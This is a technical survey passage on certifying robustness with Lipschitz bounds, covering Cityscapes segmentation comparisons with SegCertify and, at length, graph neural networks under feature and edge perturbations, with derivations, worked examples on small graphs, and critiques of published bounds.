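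Massena and colleagues tested their network on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and compared it with SegCertify, a smoothing method for segmentation, applied to an unconstrained network. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that provably keep the correct label. Pixels on which SegCertify abstains count as wrong.

| Method | Radius | Certified pixel accuracy | Runs per image | Time per image |
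|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 0.10 | 81.8% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 0.10 | 53.5% | 60 | 60 s |
| SegCertify | 0.10 | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
| Lipschitz network | 0.17 | 77.3% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 38.9% | 60 | 60 s |
| SegCertify | 0.17 | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster than SegCertify. At radius 0.10 its accuracy is close to SegCertify's best, but at 0.17 it is 7.5 points lower. The SegCertify results cover only 100 images because the method is slow. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard for Lipschitz networks to match the best smoothed segmentation networks when plenty of computing time is available.

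Part of SegCertify's advantage may come from its more accurate base network. To remove that difference, Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network on small pictures of pets. Smoothing certified more pixels than the Lipschitz bound only when it used more than 1,000 samples per image, and at that point it was about 2,000 times slower.

The medical example shows that a fast certificate can be weak. The network marks polyps, growths in the bowel, in endoscope images and takes about 0.05 seconds per image. At radius 0.1, the certificate guarantees only that the network misses no more than 61% of the polyp pixels. At radius 0.3, this limit rises to 87%. An actual attack may do less damage, because the certificate assumes that the attacker can produce any change in the logits that the Lipschitz bound allows.

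*LipSSD* (2026) extends the approach to object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and labels it. It replaces every convolutional block of SSD, an established detector, with a 1-Lipschitz block whose singular values stay close to 1.

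## How does the certificate carry over to changes in node features?

With the edges and weights fixed, a GNN is a function of only its feature matrix X, so dividing a node's margin by a Lipschitz bound gives a certified radius, just as it does for an image. For a graph convolutional network, the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is a valid bound. If the attacker can change only one node, the radius is often several times larger. Researchers have mostly used such bounds to train networks that resist attacks, and they seem not to have reported how many nodes the bounds certify.

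### The bound for a graph convolutional network

The Euclidean distance between two feature matrices treats all their entries as one long list, so a certified radius limits the total change across all nodes.

Each layer computes σ(ÂHW). If the vectors that enter the layer change by ΔH, the output changes by at most the Frobenius norm of ÂΔHW, because ReLU cannot enlarge a change. Â acts on the columns of ΔH and W acts on its rows, so

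‖ÂΔHW‖ ≤ ‖Â‖₂ · ‖ΔH‖ · ‖W‖₂.

The only new quantity is the spectral norm of Â. Let z be any vector with one number per node. The degree dᵢ counts node i's self-loop and its edges, so zᵢ² splits into dᵢ equal parts, one for the self-loop and one for each edge. Collecting these parts gives

zᵀz − zᵀÂz = Σ (zᵢ/√dᵢ − zⱼ/√dⱼ)²

zᵀz + zᵀÂz = Σ (zᵢ/√dᵢ + zⱼ/√dⱼ)² + 2 Σ zᵢ²/dᵢ,

where the sums of squared brackets run over the edges and the last sum runs over the nodes. Neither right-hand side can be negative, so every eigenvalue of Â lies between −1 and 1. Since Â is symmetric, its spectral norm is at most 1. The norm is exactly 1, because Â leaves the vector with entries √dᵢ unchanged. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks* (2020) proves the same upper limit.

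A network with K layers therefore has the Lipschitz bound

L = ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂,

and a node with margin M has certified radius M/(√2 · L). The bound doesn't depend on the number of nodes or edges. A looser proof can lose this property. *On the Importance of Sampling in Training GCNs* (2021) bounds a layer with Frobenius norms in place of spectral norms. The Frobenius norm of Â can be as large as the square root of the number of nodes, which would be 52 for a graph of Cora's size.

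The earlier warning about underestimated norms applies here too. *To Predict or to Reject* (2023), which estimates the effects of treatments on linked individuals, divides each weight matrix by a power-iteration estimate of its norm and then treats the layer as 1-Lipschitz. The paper notes that this estimate is a lower bound, so the rescaled matrix can still have norm above 1.

One run of the network gives the radii of all the nodes. The Lipschitz bound also applies to all their logits together, so the squared radii of the nodes whose predictions change can't add up to more than the squared length of the perturbation. The same limit holds for pixels in the work of Massena and colleagues. If every node in Cora had radius 0.495, a perturbation of length 5 could change at most 102 of the 2,708 predictions.

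### When the attacker controls one node

The global radius assumes that the attacker can spread the change over the whole graph in the most harmful way. Often an attacker controls only a few accounts or papers. To use this information, let eⱼ be the Euclidean length of the change in node j's vector. After one more layer, the change at node v is at most

‖W‖₂ · Σⱼ Âᵥⱼ eⱼ.

No entry of Â is negative, so the same inequality can replace each eⱼ in turn, back to the input. After K layers, the change in v's logits is at most

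L · Σᵤ (Âᴷ)ᵥᵤ · ‖change at u‖₂,

where Âᴷ is the K-th power of Â. If only node u changes, a single term is left, and

certified radius at v = M / (√2 · L · (Âᴷ)ᵥᵤ).

The entry (Âᴷ)ᵥᵤ is a sum over all K-step walks from v to u, where a step may stay in place. Each step from i to j contributes a factor 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) to its walk's term. If u is more than K steps from v, no such walk exists, so the entry is zero and changing u's features cannot affect the prediction at v.

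In this example, three nodes form a row, a–b–c, with degrees 2, 3 and 2. The network has two layers, both weight matrices have spectral norm 1, and the margin at a is 0.7. The global radius at a is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. The only two-step walk from a to c passes through b and contributes 1/√6 · 1/√6 = 1/6. The radius against an attack on c alone is therefore six times the global radius, or about 2.97.

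| Nodes the attacker can change | Factor | Certified radius at a |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.167 | 2.97 |
| b | 0.340 | 1.46 |
| a | 0.417 | 1.19 |
| all three | 0.563 | 0.88 |
| all three, global formula | 1 | 0.495 |

The factor for a group of nodes is the square root of the sum of their squared factors, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Even when the attacker can change every node, this gives 0.88, compared with 0.495 from the global formula. The global formula gives a smaller value because it allows for movement in all the graph's logits, although only the logits at node a affect the prediction there.

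An attack has less effect when it passes through a well-connected node. Suppose a hub has 99 neighbours, each connected only to the hub. The factor between two of these neighbours is 1/√200 · 1/√200 = 1/200. With the same margin and weights, the certified radius is 99.

With more layers, an attack can affect a node by changing features further away in the graph. On the path, the factor from c to a is 0 with one layer and 1/6 with two, and it approaches 2/7 as the number of layers grows. If the graph is connected, the entries of Âᴷ approach √(dᵥdᵤ) divided by the sum of all the degrees. These limits are tiny in a large graph, so a deep network reduces the effect of changing a single node. But the same averaging makes the nodes' own vectors more alike, which can shrink the margins as well.

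### Changing words instead of numbers

Cora's features are binary, with a 1 for each word that a paper contains. Flipping k entries changes the features by a Euclidean distance of √k, so a certified radius R covers every set of fewer than R² flips.

In the path example, the global radius of 0.495 doesn't cover one flip. The radius of 2.97 for attacks on c covers eight, because √8 is about 2.83 and √9 is 3. The radius for b covers two flips and the radius for a covers one. Since a single flip affects only one node, the prediction at a is safe against any single flip in the graph. It isn't certified against one flip at b together with one at c, because their factors add up to 0.507, which is more than the 0.495 the logits need to move to change the prediction.

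For the hub with 99 neighbours, the radius of 99 would cover about 9,800 flips at another neighbour. A Cora paper has only 1,433 binary features, so an attacker could flip all of that neighbour's features without changing the prediction.

These counts use only the spectral norm of the first weight matrix, W₁, which is too pessimistic for a few flips. Flipping one word adds or subtracts one row of W₁ from the node's vector after multiplication by W₁, and the length of that row may be much smaller than the spectral norm. Suppose W₁ has 1,433 rows and 16 perpendicular columns of length 1, so its spectral norm is 1. The squared lengths of the rows add up to 16, so if all rows are equally long, each has length √(16/1,433), about 0.106. The global bound then covers four flips anywhere in the graph instead of none, and the bound for c covers 28 instead of eight.

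The size of a flip also depends on how the program prepares the data. If it divides each paper's word vector by the number of words, adding a nineteenth word to a paper with 18 changes all 19 non-zero entries, and the change has length 0.054. The logits usually shrink too, so a smaller flip doesn't necessarily make the prediction safer. A certificate for binary features has to use the size of a flip after this preparation.

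### Adding or averaging the neighbours' vectors

Â's norm of 1 does not carry over to GNNs that combine neighbours differently. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the vectors of a node and its neighbours without scaling them, then passes the sum through a small neural network. It therefore uses A + I, the adjacency matrix with self-loops, in place of Â. If d is the largest degree, the spectral norm of A + I is between 1 + √d and 1 + d. It is 1 + √99, about 11, for the hub with 99 neighbours, and 100 if 100 nodes are all connected to each other. The Lipschitz bound includes this norm as a factor once for every layer.

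A larger bound doesn't always mean a smaller radius, because adding more vectors also makes the logits larger. If every node has degree d, then A + I is d times Â. Without biases, the margins and the bound grow by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. Uneven degrees do reduce the radius, because the hubs set the bound for the whole graph, while nodes with few neighbours may have small margins. The node-to-node bound lessens this reduction because it uses each node's own entries of (A + I)ᴷ.

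*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) gives a different bound for GINs, but it can't be used as a certificate because it contains a term, B · K · d, that remains even when the perturbation is zero. Here B is an upper bound on the length of the node vectors, K is the number of layers and d is the largest degree. With B = 1, two layers and a largest degree of 10, the bound allows a change of 20 in the output when the input hasn't changed. The error comes from replacing the difference between a neighbour's old and new vectors with the maximum length of a vector.

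Some networks average instead of adding. The averaging matrix P divides each row of A + I by the node's degree, so each row sums to 1. Averaging can't increase the largest change at any single node, but it can increase the total Euclidean change, because one node may contribute to many averages. If the hub's vector changes by 1, each of its 99 neighbours changes by 1/2, and the total change is almost 5. On the three-node path, the spectral norm of P is only about 1.03.

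Multiplying these norms over many layers gives a bound that is too loose. P equals D^(−1/2)ÂD^(1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, so the inner factors cancel in the power Pᴷ and leave D^(−1/2)ÂᴷD^(1/2). The spectral norm of Pᴷ is therefore at most the square root of the largest degree divided by the smallest. The node-to-node argument also works for P, so this square root enters the network's bound once, however many layers there are. For the hub it is √(100/2), about 7.1, while multiplying the norms of four layers gives more than 600.

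*Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for sums and averages on graphs with weighted edges. The bound for sums requires an upper limit on the edge weights, because otherwise the aggregation matrix's norm could be arbitrarily large. The paper also shows that a final step that adds the vectors of all n nodes has norm √n. In graph classification, adding up 100 nodes therefore multiplies the bound by 10, while averaging them multiplies it by 1/10. Averaging makes both the bound and the margins 100 times smaller than summing does, so the radius is the same.

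### Graph attention

A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight each node should give to each of its neighbours. As in a transformer, a softmax turns scores into these weights, and the layer generally has no finite Lipschitz constant. Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, restore a finite constant by rescaling the scores. If q is the learned vector that scores the neighbours, their method, LipschitzNorm, gives neighbour i the score

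(q · xᵢ) / (‖q‖₂ · maxⱼ ‖xⱼ‖₂),

where the maximum runs over the neighbourhood. The score now always lies between −1 and 1. When the neighbours' vectors are long, the scores react less to changes, which removes the growth that made the original constant infinite.

Dasoulas and colleagues prove that a node that combines n vectors then has Lipschitz constant at most

e/√n + √8.

This is 4.2 for n = 4 and 3.1 for n = 100. It can be far from exact. With a single input, the weight is always 1 and the layer copies the vector, so the true constant is 1, but the formula gives 5.5.

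The limit on the scores also prevents attention from concentrating on one neighbour among many. The largest weight is at most e² (about 7.4) times the smallest, so with 100 neighbours, no weight can exceed 7%.

This bound covers one neighbourhood at a time. A change at one node affects the neighbourhoods of all its neighbours, so the bound for the whole graph is larger by a factor of up to the square root of the largest degree. On the three-node path, each attention layer has a bound of about 8.0, so two layers together have a bound of about 64. With weight matrices of norm 1 and the same margin of 0.7, the global radius falls from 0.495 to about 0.008.

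Dasoulas and colleagues wanted to train deeper networks, not to certify predictions. LipschitzNorm kept the gradients of the attention weights stable in a 20-layer GAT on Cora, where they otherwise grew to about 10⁸ during training. With 30 layers, it raised test accuracy from 29.5% to 69.3%. The experiments include no attacks or certified radii.

### Limiting a filter's response

A GCN layer uses only one step of the graph at a time. A graph filter combines several steps, with a learned coefficient for each:

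h₁x + h₂Sx + h₃S²x + …,

where x has one number per node and S is a symmetric matrix that describes the graph, such as Â. Arghal, Lei and Bidokhti (2021), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*, control the filter through its frequency response,

r(λ) = h₁ + h₂λ + h₃λ² + …

The eigenvectors of S are perpendicular, and the filter multiplies the part of x along each one by r(λ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The filter's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest value of |r(λ)| over the eigenvalues of S.

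For example, the filter x − Âx has response 1 − λ. On the three-node path, the eigenvalues of Â are 1, 1/2 and −1/6, so the responses are 0, 1/2 and 7/6. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these, 7/6, or about 1.17. Adding the norms of the two terms would give a looser bound of 2.

Arghal and colleagues state this result for every ℓp distance, but it holds in general only for Euclidean distance. The filter Âx has response λ, so by this result its Lipschitz constant on the path should be 1. In ℓ∞ distance the constant is larger, because raising all three inputs by 1 raises the output at b by 1.15.

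During training, they limit the response of every filter to a chosen value c at each eigenvalue. Two gaps separate this from a certificate:

- A layer with several features per node contains one filter for each pair of input and output features. At each eigenvalue, these responses form a matrix, and the layer's constant is the largest spectral norm of these matrices. With 16 input and 16 output features, limiting each response to c still allows a constant of 16c.
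- The printed algorithm clips the coefficients in rotated coordinates, which doesn't enforce the intended limit. For eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1 and a limit of 1, it accepts the response 0.577 + 0.707λ, which is 1.28 at λ = 1.

Both gaps are easy to close after training by computing the spectral norm of each matrix of responses.

If the graph changes over time, so do its eigenvalues. In that case, Arghal and colleagues impose the limit at randomly sampled eigenvalues and prove that it holds for most others with high probability. In one experiment they used 1,000 samples. By their formula, a filter with five coefficients would meet the limit on about 89% of the eigenvalues, with 95% confidence, but a worst-case certificate requires the limit to hold on all of them. For a single filter, this can be checked without sampling, because the filter is a polynomial and a program can find its largest value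 on an interval by checking the ends and the points where its slope is zero.

The experiments measure robustness to noise and attacks but report no certified radii. In one task, a network has to find where a signal on a graph started. In another, it steers a flock of agents that see only their neighbours. The constrained networks were more robust to Gaussian noise than ordinary ones, and about as robust to an ℓ∞ attack as networks trained on that attack. The steering task has no classes, so it has no margin, but a Lipschitz bound would still limit how much sensor errors can change the agents' actions.

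Juvina, Neacșu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Graph Neural Networks Subject to a Tight Lipschitz Constraint*, use the graph's eigenvalues to control the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. They report a tight expression for this constant that reduces the size of the matrices involved by a factor equal to the square of the number of nodes. For example, a layer on Cora with 16 input and 16 output features, written out in full, is a matrix with about 1.9 billion entries. Splitting it by eigenvalue leaves matrices with 256 entries each.

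Some layers have one weight matrix W₀ for the node's own vector and another, W₁, for the combined vectors of its neighbours. The matrix for eigenvalue λ is then W₀ + λW₁. Its spectral norm is a convex function of λ, so it is largest at either the smallest or the largest eigenvalue, and only two small matrices need checking.

Juvina and colleagues defend against feature attacks on a fixed graph by keeping the network's Lipschitz constant below a chosen limit during training. After each update, they move the weights back to the allowed set. Because a tight constant bounds the worst case, it could give every node a true certified radius. However, they report how effective the constrained network is at node classification, not its certified accuracy.

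Several other methods lower a Lipschitz bound but don't use it to compute certified radii. Jia, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Node-Level Adversarial Defenses by Lipschitz Regularization of Graph Neural Networks*, estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and penalise it during training. *A General Recipe for Contractive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) penalises singular values so that each update brings nearby inputs closer together. Eliasof, Murari and colleagues achieve the same property with layers based on differential equations, and find that it improves resistance to attacks.

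### Orthonormal weights and average robustness

Abbahaddou and colleagues start from a worst-case bound much like the one above, allowing every node's features to change by up to ε. The output at node v then changes by at most L · ε times the sum of row v of Âᴷ, which they describe as a sum of normalised walks. They count walks of K − 1 steps, but the walks have K steps because each of the K layers adds one. On the three-node path with two layers, the sum is 0.92 for a and 1.12 for b.

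They conclude that feature attacks do more damage in dense graphs because these have more walks. But each walk has a smaller weight in a dense graph. If all nodes have the same degree, every row of Âᴷ sums to 1, whether the graph is a ring or connects every pair of nodes. Uneven degrees matter more than density. In a star graph, the hub with 99 neighbours has a row sum of 7.0 for one layer, although the graph has the fewest edges that can connect 100 nodes.

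At this point, dividing the margin by the bound would give a certified radius. Abbahaddou and colleagues instead bound the average behaviour. They define a network's vulnerability as the probability that a perturbation within the budget moves the output by more than a threshold σ. Markov's inequality limits this probability to the average movement divided by σ. If D is the worst-case movement, the result is

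vulnerability ≤ D/σ.

This step weakens the worst-case bound without adding anything. For example, if D = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, no perturbation can move the output by more than 0.3, so the vulnerability is zero, but the theorem only limits it to 60%. If D is larger than σ, the theorem's limit is above 100%, which every probability satisfies.

A low average vulnerability doesn't rule out an attack. Abbahaddou and colleagues argue that their average robustness implies worst-case robustness because the average includes the worst perturbations. But if 1% of the possible perturbations change the output, the average vulnerability is only 1%, and an attacker will choose from that 1%. Abbahaddou and colleagues also estimate vulnerability by random sampling, which can easily miss rare harmful perturbations.

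GCORN, a version of the GCN based on this theory, makes the weight matrices nearly orthonormal by running the Björck iteration each time it uses them. The extra computation depends on the width of the layers, not the size of the graph. The experiments compared GCORN with an ordinary GCN and four defences, including the penalty from Parseval networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent under two attacks. PGD uses the network's gradients to alter the features, and Nettack is the targeted attack of Zügner and colleagues, here applied to features. CiteSeer, PubMed and OGBN-Arxiv are citation networks like Cora, and CS links researchers who have co-written papers.

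| Data | PGD: GCN | PGD: Parseval | PGD: GCORN | Nettack: GCN | Nettack: Parseval | Nettack: GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 54.1 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 68.3 |
| CiteSeer | 52.3 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 77.5 |
| PubMed | 66.1 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 60.0 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| CS | 71.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 | 55.8 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 67.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

GCORN did best in 18 of 20 comparisons, some of which used random noise at two levels. On most of these datasets, the Parseval penalty gives more than half of the improvement, so controlling the weights seems to matter more than the exact method. The Nettack results cover only 40 target nodes, so each node accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Abbahaddou and colleagues also classify one of their attacks as poisoning, which a Lipschitz certificate doesn't cover.

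All these numbers are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The paper also includes certified accuracies for Cora, and GCORN's are higher than the GCN's for every number of added and deleted words tested, but they come from randomised smoothing rather than from GCORN's weights and margins. If the Björck iteration has converged, GCORN's Lipschitz bound is close to 1, and the runs that measured its accuracy could also have given a certified radius for every node.

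### The missing certified accuracies

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report certified accuracy for a GNN under feature perturbations, computed from a Lipschitz bound and a margin. Recent work comes close in three ways.

Chernikova, Laber and colleagues, in *Robustness and Generalization in Uncertainty-Aware Message Passing Neural Networks* (2026), certify node classification against changes in the node features, measured by Euclidean distance. They treat the features as uncertain measurements and follow the mean and spread of their distribution through the network. The activation functions make an exact calculation difficult, so the method approximates these functions with polynomials. The resulting certificates are probabilistic.

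*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies how a network's error under attack on its training data relates to its error under attack on new data. Such a result concerns the average error over many examples, so a user can't determine from it whether the prediction at a particular node is safe.

Certified accuracies exist for other methods. *AGNNCert* (2025) divides the graph into subgraphs and certifies predictions against arbitrary changes to edges, nodes and features. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (2023) certifies against feature changes by randomised smoothing, and other researchers replace the network with a simpler relaxed problem. Results from these methods can't replace the missing ones, because the methods measure perturbations differently, often by the number of nodes or features changed.

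The missing experiment could be run mostly with existing methods. It would involve training a GCN on Cora with orthonormal weights and a loss that rewards large margins, bounding the weight norms from above, and counting the correctly classified nodes whose radius covers one flipped word, then two, and so on. Reporting both the global radius and the radius for an attack on a single neighbour would also show how much the node-to-node bound improves the radius on a real graph.

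## Can the same argument certify against added or removed edges?

The argument also applies to edges, but in its simplest form it rarely certifies a prediction against even one edited edge. On the three-node path from the previous section, a two-layer network would need a margin of 3.8 to be certified against the loss of one edge, but no such network can have a margin above 2.45. A version that tracks the change from node to node does much better, at least in small examples. Several papers give bounds of this general kind, but none of those discussed here reports how many predictions its bound certifies on a real graph.

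### What is different about edges

Even a tiny certified radius covers some attacks on features, because features can change by arbitrarily small amounts. The smallest attack on the graph's structure adds or removes one whole edge, so a certificate whose radius is too small to include that change covers no structural attacks.

A feature change also enters the network only once, at the input, whereas an edge change alters the normalised adjacency matrix Â, which is applied in each of the K layers.

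The effect of editing edges also depends on the features. In a network without biases, the effect is zero if every feature is zero, and it doubles if all the features are doubled. No single number can therefore bound the network's sensitivity to edges for all feature matrices, so the bound has to include the size of X.

### The bound

Take K graph convolutional layers without biases, whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1. Let Â′ be the normalised adjacency matrix after the edit, and let E = Â′ − Â. H and H′ are the node vectors that enter a layer on the original and the edited graph. The layer combines neighbours before it applies its weights, and at that point the two graphs differ by

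Â′H′ − ÂH = Â′(H′ − H) + EH.

The first term on the right is the difference carried over from earlier layers. Â′ is itself a normalised adjacency matrix, so its spectral norm is 1 and it cannot enlarge that difference. The second term is new in this layer. Its length is at most ‖E‖ · ‖H‖, where ‖E‖ is the spectral norm of E and ‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm. None of the layers can lengthen its input, so ‖H‖ is at most ‖X‖. The weights and the ReLU cannot enlarge the total either. Each layer therefore adds at most ‖E‖ · ‖X‖, and after K layers

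change in the logits ≤ K · ‖E‖ · ‖X‖.

As before, a prediction can change only if the logits move by at least M/√2. The prediction at a node with margin M is therefore safe if

M > √2 · K · ‖E‖ · ‖X‖.

Limiting the weight norms to 1 loses no generality, because larger weights raise the bound and the largest possible margin by the same factor.

If the attacker also changes the features, the logits move by at most K · ‖E‖ · ‖X‖ plus the length of the change in X.

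### Removing one edge from a path

On the path a–b–c, removing the edge b–c lowers b's degree from 3 to 2 and c's from 2 to 1, counting self-loops. Four different entries of Â change:

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a–b | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| b with itself | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| b–c | 0.41 | 0 |
| c with itself | 0.50 | 1 |

The spectral norm of the difference is about 0.78. If each node's feature vector has length 1, then ‖X‖ = √3. With two layers, the logits can move by at most 2 × 0.78 × √3, or about 2.7, so certification needs a margin above √2 × 2.7, or about 3.8.

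No network of this kind has such a margin, because the vector of all three nodes' logits has length at most √3, and the gap between two logits is at most √2 times that, or about 2.45.

For any graph, the margin is at most √2 · ‖X‖, and certification requires a margin greater than √2 · K · ‖E‖ · ‖X‖. The bound therefore certifies nothing once K · ‖E‖ reaches 1, whatever the weights and features are.

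The bound still fails when K · ‖E‖ ≥ 1, even if ‖X‖ is replaced in each layer with the actual length of the vectors that enter it. That length is often smaller, but the logits are never longer than any of those vectors, so the largest possible margin shrinks too.

### Which edits change the matrix least

Edits between well-connected nodes change Â less. Suppose the less connected end of an edge has m edges, including the one in question and leaving out the self-loop. Then adding or removing that edge gives

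‖E‖ ≤ 2/m.

The proof for removing an edge has two steps. First, the degrees of the edge's two endpoints each drop by one, which rescales their rows and columns and changes the matrix by at most 1/m. Second, deleting the rescaled entry for the edge changes the matrix by at most another 1/m. Adding an edge reverses these steps.

The exact values are often smaller than this limit. The last column gives the largest number of layers for which K · ‖E‖ is below 1.

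| Edge removed | ‖E‖ | Most layers |
|---|---|---|
| The only edge between two otherwise isolated nodes | 1 | none |
| b–c on the path | 0.78 | 1 |
| One edge of a hub with 99 neighbours | 0.51 | 1 |
| One edge of a triangle | 0.50 | 1 |
| One edge among 100 nodes that are all connected | 0.010 | 98 |

The hub's many edges do not help, because the node at the other end loses its only edge. That node's diagonal entry in Â rises from 1/2 to 1, and ‖E‖ is at least as large as any entry of E, so ‖E‖ is at least 1/2. For two or more layers, the bound can therefore never certify a prediction against removing a node's only edge.

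‖E‖ also depends on where the edits are. If ten edges disappear from separate parts of the graph, so that no node or neighbour is affected twice, ‖E‖ is only as large as the largest of the ten separate changes. Ten removals around one node can add up to a larger ‖E‖. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021) reach similar conclusions for graph filters in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*. Their upper bound is smallest when the edits add or remove edges between high-degree nodes and are spread out over the graph.

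### Following only the affected nodes

Large graphs create another problem because ‖X‖ includes every node, even those an edit cannot affect. Suppose a graph of Cora's size had four edges and a feature vector of length 1 at every node. Then ‖X‖ would be 52, and a two-layer network would need a margin of at least 29 to be certified against one removed edge. But each node's logit vector would have length at most 1, so its margin could not exceed 1.41.

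The node-to-node argument from the previous section removes most of this waste. Let e(v) be the length of the change at node v, and let h(i) be the length of node i's vector on the original graph. In each layer,

new e(v) ≤ Σᵢ Â′ᵥᵢ e(i) + Σᵢ |Eᵥᵢ| h(i).

The change starts at zero at every node because both graphs have the same features. E has non-zero entries only at the two ends of the edited edge and in the links to their neighbours, so after K layers the change has reached only nodes within K steps of either end. Swapping the two graphs gives a second valid bound, and a program can use the smaller one.

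These are the results for the path when the edge b–c disappears, again with two layers and features of length 1:

| Node | Largest possible margin | Margin needed, global bound | Margin needed, node by node |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.31 | 3.81 | 0.58 |
| b | 1.59 | 3.81 | 1.45 |
| c | 1.31 | 3.81 | 2.31 |

With the margin of 0.7 from the earlier example, the bound now certifies the prediction at a. It still cannot cover c, which loses its only neighbour.

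The bound on the change at a cannot be any smaller. Suppose that each node has one feature, equal to 1 at a and b and −1 at c, and that both weights are 1. Removing the edge b–c then raises the output at a from 0.59 to 1. This change of 0.41 equals the bound, and multiplying it by √2 gives the required margin of 0.58.

The improvement is larger in a large graph. Suppose that a node in the graph with four edges at every node loses one edge, and that the two ends of that edge have no neighbours in common. The node-by-node bound certifies the node's prediction if its margin is above 0.59, whereas the global bound needs a margin of at least 29. Experiments are needed to determine how many nodes in a trained network have such margins.

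### One edit can be tested directly

A single known edit doesn't require a bound, because we can make the edit, rerun the network and check whether the prediction changes. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, and each pair allows one edit, which either adds or removes an edge. In a two-layer network, an edit can affect a node's prediction only if at least one end of the edge is within two steps of that node. It is therefore practical to test all one-edge edits and get an exact answer.

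Checking each combination of edits separately is infeasible for larger attacks because the number of combinations grows too fast. Cora has about 6.7 trillion possible pairs of edits. A bound is useful when it covers all of them at once, but it must then use the worst E the attacker's budget allows, not the E of one chosen edit.

Node degrees can bound the effect of many edits at once. Suppose an attacker may remove five edges, and every node that could lose an edge starts with at least 100. Each removal changes the matrix by at most 2/96, because both endpoints still have at least 96 edges just before it. The five removals together change the matrix by at most 0.104, so K · ‖E‖ is at most about 0.21 for two layers. In a graph like Cora, where most nodes have only a few edges, this bound becomes too large to be useful after very few removals.

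### Stability of graph filters

Researchers in signal processing study the same question under the name of stability, asking how much a graph filter's output changes when the matrix S that describes the graph changes slightly. This approach suits graphs with weighted edges. *Training Stable Graph Neural Networks Through Constrained Learning* (Cerviño, Ruiz and Ribeiro, 2021) gives the examples of friendships that strengthen or weaken and wireless channels disturbed by their surroundings.

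Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2020) provided the standard theory in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*. Suppose that every edge weight grows by a small fraction ε. Each eigenvalue λ of S then becomes (1 + ε)λ, and the filter's frequency response r(λ) changes by about ε · λ · r′(λ), where r′ is the slope of the response. Gama and colleagues call a filter integral Lipschitz if some constant C satisfies

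|λ · r′(λ)| ≤ C for all λ.

The response then changes by at most about Cε, however large the eigenvalue is. Such a filter's response may change sharply near λ = 0 but must level off at large eigenvalues. At λ = 10, for example, its slope can be at most C/10. The filter therefore cannot easily distinguish large eigenvalues from one another.

Other perturbations also change the eigenvectors of S, so the bound has to account for that change. According to Cerviño and colleagues, the constants in existing stability analyses can depend on the number of layers and features, the number of nodes, and the mismatch between the old and new eigenvectors. The bound of Gama and colleagues also leaves a remainder of order ε², which is negligible when ε is tiny. Adding or removing a whole edge is not a tiny change, so the result does not certify a prediction without a limit on the remainder.

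The theory can still help train a more stable network. Arghal and colleagues note that limiting the slope of the response enforces this stability, just as limiting the response itself controls sensitivity to features. The slope of a polynomial is another polynomial in the same coefficients, so they can reuse their method of sampling eigenvalues and adjusting the coefficients.

To train a stable network, Cerviño and colleagues minimise the usual loss under the constraint that random changes to the graph raise the average loss by no more than Cε. A multiplier sets the weight of this constraint, rising while the network violates it and falling once the network satisfies it.

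They tested the method on MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings. The nodes are films, the edges record how strongly the ratings of two films correlate, and the network predicts missing ratings. With ε = 0.2 and C = 0.25, the loss could rise by at most 0.05 on average. The table gives the root-mean-square error on new ratings, which run from 1 to 5.

| Size of perturbation | 1 layer, ordinary | 1 layer, constrained | 2 layers, ordinary | 2 layers, constrained |
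|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.863 | 0.870 | 0.858 | 0.848 |
| 0.2 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 1.123 | 0.848 |
| 0.5 | 1.018 | 0.939 | 2.033 | 0.950 |

The second layer makes the ordinary network much more sensitive, as expected when the graph acts once per layer, and the constraint removes most of this increase. But the constraint applies to an average over random perturbations, three of which are drawn at each training step. An attacker looks for a perturbation far worse than average, so the result gives no guarantee for any single prediction.

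### A bound that holds for whole edges

Velasco, Rychtenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Graph neural networks and non-commuting operators*, prove a bound without a remainder. Let S and S′ be two matrices with spectral norm at most 1, and let E be their difference. For the second power,

S′² − S² = S′E + ES,

so the norm of this difference is at most 2‖E‖. In the same way, the k-th power changes by at most k‖E‖. Adding up the terms of a filter, each with its coefficient, bounds the change in the whole filter.

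For example, the filter 0.5x + 0.3Sx + 0.2S²x changes by at most (0.3 + 2 × 0.2)‖E‖ · ‖x‖, or 0.7‖E‖ · ‖x‖. On the path with b–c removed, this bound is 0.54‖x‖. Calculating it requires only the coefficients and ‖E‖, and it remains valid for large edits.

Velasco and colleagues developed this for several graphs that share the same nodes, such as two different measures of similarity between films. A filter may then multiply the graphs' matrices S₁ and S₂ in any order, which generally affects the result. Their bound counts how often each matrix occurs in each term and multiplies that count by the absolute value of the term's coefficient. In −5S₁S₂S₁ + 3S₁²S₂, S₁ occurs twice in each term and S₂ once, so a change in S₁ counts 5 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 16 times and a change in S₂ counts 5 + 3 = 8 times.

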